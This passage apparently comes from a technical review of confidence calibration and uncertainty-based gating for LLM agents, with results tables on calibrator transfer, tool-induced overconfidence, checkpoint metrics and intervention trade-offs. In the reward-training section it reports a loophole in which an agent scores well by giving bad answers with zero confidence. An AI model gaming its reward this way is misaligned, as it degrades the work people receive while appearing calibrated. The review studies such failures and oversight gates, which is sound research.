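| Trained on | Applied to | Calibration error: transferred | Calibration error: trained on target | AUROC: transferred | AUROC: trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
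| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |

Ranking transferred much better than calibration. The clearest case is HLE, where the transferred HTC ranked the runs as well as the one trained on HLE but had a calibration error of 0.504. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to different patterns of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that HLE is far harder. The errors of their untrained baselines imply that the agents answered only about 10% of the questions correctly, while the transferred HTC must have given their answers an average confidence of about 60%.

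If so, the fix is easy. Lowering the constant $b$ reduces every confidence without changing their order, and the HotpotQA experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that a few dozen runs with known outcomes are often enough for that kind of correction. The transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA is a worse problem because the AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629, and adjusting the constant cannot reverse that drop.

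HTC's good calibration on HLE also seems less impressive given its Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.090. If 10% of the answers are right, always stating a 10% chance of being right gives the same score.

In the hardest test, Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on seven pooled question sets and tested it on GAIA. Its calibration error was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686, and its Brier score was 0.245, close to the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give. A calibrator trained on other tasks may be a reasonable starting point for a new one, but this evidence suggests it can't yet do much to distinguish successes from failures on GAIA.

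All these transfers are between tasks. Moving a calibrator to a different model could be harder, given how much the same score varied between models in the τ²-bench tests.

### Search raises confidence in wrong answers, and code lowers it

The tools an agent uses also affect how overconfident it is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one given instructions for using a tool, and one trained to use it with reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows each version's average confidence in its answers to the questions that all three got wrong.

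| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent can mistake finding a relevant page for finding the answer.

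This explanation is plausible, but every search question was factual and every Python question was mathematical, so the difference could come partly from the kind of question. Python also lowered the untrained agent's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so its lower confidence may partly reflect trouble with the tool. Even with Python, the agents were about 87% to 92% sure of their wrong answers.

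The pattern suggests that confidence scores may not be comparable between agents. Someone who sets a confidence threshold on a coding agent and applies it to a search agent would probably accept too many wrong answers.

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately, by rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. One version of the reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the confidence $q$. With this reward, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQA fell from 0.610 to 0.027, but its accuracy also fell, from 34.8% to 21.2%. A wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, the same as a right answer with zero confidence, so an agent can avoid penalties by giving bad answers and reporting zero confidence in them.

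A second version closes the loophole by always paying at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive constants. With this reward, the calibration error fell to 0.192 and accuracy rose slightly, to 36.6%. The AUROC also improved, from 0.702 to 0.763, so the agent had learned more than to lower all its confidences.

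The agents were trained without the SimpleQA questions and with only a fixed copy of Wikipedia to search. Xuan and colleagues report that the improvement in calibration persisted with live web search. For mathematics, they trained a separate agent with Python and the same reward. Its calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but was still high on the harder AIME 2025 problems, where it fell from 0.687 to 0.519. They did not test whether training on search questions would also improve an agent's calibration in mathematics. All their models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

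## Warnings during a task, and acting on them

A score for a finished trajectory can help a user decide whether to accept the result, and UProp's selective-prediction tests measured this use. But the score comes too late to prevent a mistake such as a wrong booking. A warning has to arrive while the agent can still change course, so it can use only what has happened so far. Some versions of the methods above therefore can't provide warnings, such as those with position weights that depend on the total number of steps. RUPA's tests on trajectories cut off early are among the few that check how well a propagation method ranks unfinished trajectories.

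### Calibration at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point during a run when someone reads the score, for example after every step. By Lin and colleagues' definition, a forecast of task success is calibrated along the trajectory only if it is calibrated at each step number separately. For example, 80% of the runs with a forecast of 0.8 at step 10 should succeed, and so should 80% of the runs with that forecast at step 20.

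Their proposed metric, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), is less strict. It pairs the forecast at each checkpoint with the final outcome of the run, pools the pairs across all steps, and computes the ordinary expected calibration error over them.

Pooling checkpoints from different steps can hide large errors. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 60. At step 2 all the runs are still going, and the agent gives each a 0.5 chance of success, which is 0.1 too low. By step 6, 50 runs have ended, 45 of them successfully. Only 15 of the other 50 will succeed, but the agent still gives each a 0.5 chance, which is 0.2 too high. All 150 checkpoints have a forecast of 0.5, and 75 of them belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero.

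Computing the calibration error separately for each step number is of limited help, because small groups inflate it. On HotpotQA, the error in the agent's stated chance of success was 2.3 times as high at the worst step number as it was with all steps pooled. But when Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecast with the same group sizes, the median ratio was 2.2. They therefore also report the signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the success rate at that point in the run. It needs less data and shows whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

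### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues had four models state at every step how likely they were to complete the task. Two of them answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps, and the other two worked on ALFWorld's household tasks in at most 50. The baseline was a simple statistical model that used only the step number. A positive gap in the table means overconfidence.

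| Agent | Task | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 | above the baseline | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence ranked the runs clearly better than the step number only for Gemini. For Qwen2.5-32B, its lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and on ALFWorld the step number ranked the runs much better. The step number also had the lower TC-ECE in all four cases. For Qwen3.5-9B, for example, it was 0.021 compared with 0.209 for stated confidence. The TC-ECE comparison is a bit unfair, because the step-number baseline learned from past outcomes and the agents' forecasts did not.

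All four models became more overconfident as their runs went on, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. The HotpotQA figures for Qwen2.5-32B suggest why. Its average forecast was about 0.49 at step 1 and 0.45 at step 6, while the success rate among runs that reached each step fell from 66% to 13%. The agent hardly adjusted its forecast for not having finished yet, which is the only information the baseline uses.

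On ALFWorld, the step number is also related to the type of task. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16.3 steps and a 97% success rate on the easiest type, and 46.1 steps and a 13.5% success rate on the hardest.

The step number is still a poor warning because every run at step 10 gets the same score, so an operator can't use it to choose which of several agents to check. Its AUROC is high because the calculation pools steps and compares late checkpoints of failing runs with early checkpoints of successful ones. Because of this pooling, these AUROCs also don't show how well stated confidence ranks runs at the same step, which an operator would need to know.

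An agent's calibration also depends on what it is asked to rate. In the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of completing the task by 0.42, but its confidence in its latest action was 0.31 too low. A gate tuned on one of these ratings would behave quite differently with the other.

### Agents that act on their own doubts

A poorly calibrated score might still be useful if it makes the agent reconsider at the right moments. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) tested this with AUQ in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. Almeida and colleagues tested it with their simplified SAUP on SWE-Rebench, a set of real software-engineering tasks. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) plans to extend the Recurrent Confidence Chain to agents that use tools.

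| Work | Trigger | Action | Comparison at equal compute | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (AUQ) | stated confidence below a threshold, 0.85 by default | reconsider the step and sample new actions | approximate: a vote over six samples at every step | +10.7 points on ALFWorld, +13.6 on WebShop |
| Almeida and colleagues | low confidence under a simplified SAUP | resample the step | none stated | up to +15.6 points |
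| Mao | a pattern in the confidence over time | an early warning, planned | none | not tested |

With AUQ, the agent writes a confidence and a short explanation of its doubts at every step, and both stay in its memory. If the confidence is below the threshold, the agent discards the proposed action, reads the explanation and samples three new proposals, each of which it can revise up to three times. It then adds up the confidences of the proposals that agree and chooses the action with the highest total. If two proposals to open a drawer have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and one to go to the desk has 0.95, the agent opens the drawer, because its total is 1.6 and the desk's is 0.95.

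The tests used 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Doubts kept in memory, no reconsidering | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Check every step once | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Vote over six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reconsider when unsure, doubts not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full AUQ | 74.3% | 42.9% |

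AUQ's improvement over the plain agent on ALFWorld is probably real. AUQ completed 20 tasks that the plain agent failed and failed 5 that the plain agent completed, a split that would be unlikely by chance. Its lead over voting is only about seven tasks on ALFWorld and eight on WebShop. The voting agent probably used more computation than AUQ, since it wrote six outputs at every step.

It is less clear that the confidence score caused the improvement. In a separate test with the full history available, raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 made the agent reconsider 77% of its steps instead of 36%, and success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. The agent did best when it reconsidered most of its steps, which suggests that much of the benefit came from extra thinking rather than from choosing when to think. A baseline that reconsidered the same number of steps at random would have separated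 the two effects, but AUQ doesn't include one.

Almeida and colleagues (ICLR workshop, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their largest reported gain was 15.6 percentage points in pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. Resampling made the agents 1.2 to 3.0 times slower, and an agent that spent the same extra time on a second attempt or on running more tests might have gained as much. The reported fall of 6% to 20% in a trajectory's average uncertainty is weak evidence of better work. If an agent resamples its most uncertain steps and keeps the more confident versions, the average falls even when the new steps are no better.

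Mao's proposal does not test interventions, but it gives a good example of what an average can miss. Two seven-step runs have average confidences of 0.934 and 0.884. The second run fails, after its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.61 at the fourth step and then recovers. A rule that flags any one-step fall of more than 0.25 would catch this run with three steps to go. Whether the rule would work in general depends on how often successful runs also dip. In Xinghao Zhao's study of school mathematics, more than four in five of the chains that wavered were right.

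### Interruptions that break good runs

Every intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the net effect as

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it breaks. Intervening raises the success rate only if $p > d/(r+d)$. An agent that usually succeeds has little to gain and a lot to lose.

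In one study, a small language model trained as a critic to predict failure at each step reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, far above the scores of most methods in the agent literature. When the critic's predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, at most three times per run. On HotpotQA, the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5% with the best version of the intervention. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%, and Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%. On ALFWorld, where the agents mostly failed, the best versions raised success rates by between 0.5 and 2.8 points.

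Such an accurate critic can do so much damage partly because the AUROC describes single steps, while a run can have up to 15 steps and the critic can raise a false alarm at each one. The 1,372 steps in the test set also came from only 21 tasks, so there were far fewer than 1,372 independent cases. Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the agents, which differ greatly in how well they cope with a correction mid-task. They estimate that even perfect failure prediction would add only 4 to 8 points.

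They recommend a trial on 50 tasks before anyone switches such a system on. In their ALFWorld trial, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the intervention turned 12% of the failures into successes and 56% of the successes into failures. The failure rate was above the break-even rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so the formula correctly predicted a small gain. The 56% is a rough figure because it is based on very few successes. Some of the outcomes would probably also have changed if the agent had run twice without the intervention.

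AUQ did much less harm on ALFWorld. It turned 39% of the plain agent's failures into successes and 6% of its successes into failures, so by the same formula its break-even failure rate is about 13%. (The published figures, 14.3% and 3.6%, are shares of all tasks.) One reason may be that with AUQ, the agent reconsiders an action before taking it, whereas the critic's warning comes after the agent has acted. The two studies also used different models, which may explain some or all of the difference.

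### The value of intervening

Rescue and breakage rates describe an average run. The decision at a particular step depends on how much better the expected result would be with the intervention than without it:

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervention } i,\ h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\ h]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $U$ is the value of the outcome, minus any costs. Lin and colleagues illustrate how this quantity differs from failure risk with two agents, one about to open the wrong file and the other about to email the wrong person.

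Suppose both agents have a 20% chance of failing if they continue. Success is worth 1. Failing because of the wrong file is worth 0, since somebody can run the task again, but failing because of the email is worth −9, since nobody can take it back. Having a person check the next action lowers the chance of failure to 2% but subtracts 0.25 from the value of the outcome.

| Next action | Continue | Check first | Value of checking |
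|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 0.80 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Send an email | −1.00 | 0.55 | +1.55 |

A threshold on failure risk leads to the same decision for both agents, so it either wastes a check on the file or lets the email go out unchecked. Perfect calibration wouldn't help, since both risks are exactly 20%. Timing also matters, because once the email has gone to the wrong person, the failure risk is close to 100%, but a check can no longer change the outcome and only adds a loss of 0.25.

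A threshold on risk is the best rule if an agent can only continue or stop and stopping always has the same payoff, because stopping then becomes more valuable relative to continuing as the risk rises. But agents usually have more options, and the payoffs change as they work.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and then tried three actions from the same state: continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, where even the expert could no longer complete the task. The two kinds of state were mixed together across the whole range of risk scores, so no threshold could separate them.

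They then trained two versions of the same controller on the same 26 features of the run so far, one to predict whether the agent would fail and the other to predict the result if the expert took over. The average loss compared with the best available action was 0.513 for the first version and 0.094 for the second. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

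Those tests assumed a perfect expert. A live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 instead. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while routing by failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The trained controller used the stronger model less, so extra compute can't explain its lead. Its advantage was small on mathematics and question answering, where the only intervention was having the same model recheck its answer.

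The obstacle to wider use is the training data. Zhang and colleagues needed an environment they could reset to the same state and continue from in different ways. This is easy in a simulated household, but a company can't take back an email that a real customer has read and try a different version to see which works better.

### What would justify using a score as a gate

A gate is a rule that blocks an agent's next action until something else happens, such as a human check. A high AUROC doesn't justify a gate by itself, as Vasudev and colleagues' critic shows. The most direct evidence would come from assigning tasks at random to an agent with the gate, an agent without it, and an agent that gets the same number of interventions at random steps. If the gate doesn't beat the random interventions, the score adds nothing. The operator should fix the threshold before the test. The test should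 also use the same model, tools and intervention as in deployment, because the results above vary so much between them.

False alarms can determine whether a gate helps. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs would fail, and that the gate stops 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 good runs. More than two thirds of its alarms are then false. If the intervention rescues 40% of the failing runs it stops and breaks 10% of the good ones it stops, the agent completes 14 more tasks than it would without the gate. If it breaks 25% of those good runs, the agent completes 13 fewer. The gate catches 80% of failures in both cases, so a developer who reports only that figure hasn't shown whether the gate helps.

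The 20 failures without an alarm need separate attention because they may include the most harmful ones. An alarm that comes after the damage should also count as a miss. Many misses will be confident errors. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence in its first wrong action was 0.86, so an error at that level would pass AUQ's default threshold of 0.85.

Reconsidering a step can make this worse. In AUQ's tests, confidence rose after more than 90% of the reconsidered steps, and it often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs started out more confident and had less room to rise. But Zhang and colleagues also describe agents that reasoned their way to a plausible but wrong plan and then carried it out with high confidence. A second gate that relied on the new confidence would let these agents through.

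Only an audit of the actions that the gate lets through can show how common such errors are. If reviewers check 300 of these actions at random and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. For sending emails or deleting records, 1% may still be too high. For these cases, Lin and colleagues discuss withholding whole classes of irreversible actions in advance instead of judging each action by its score. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing email takes more time than using a confidence threshold, but it also covers the emails that the agent is wrongly sure about.
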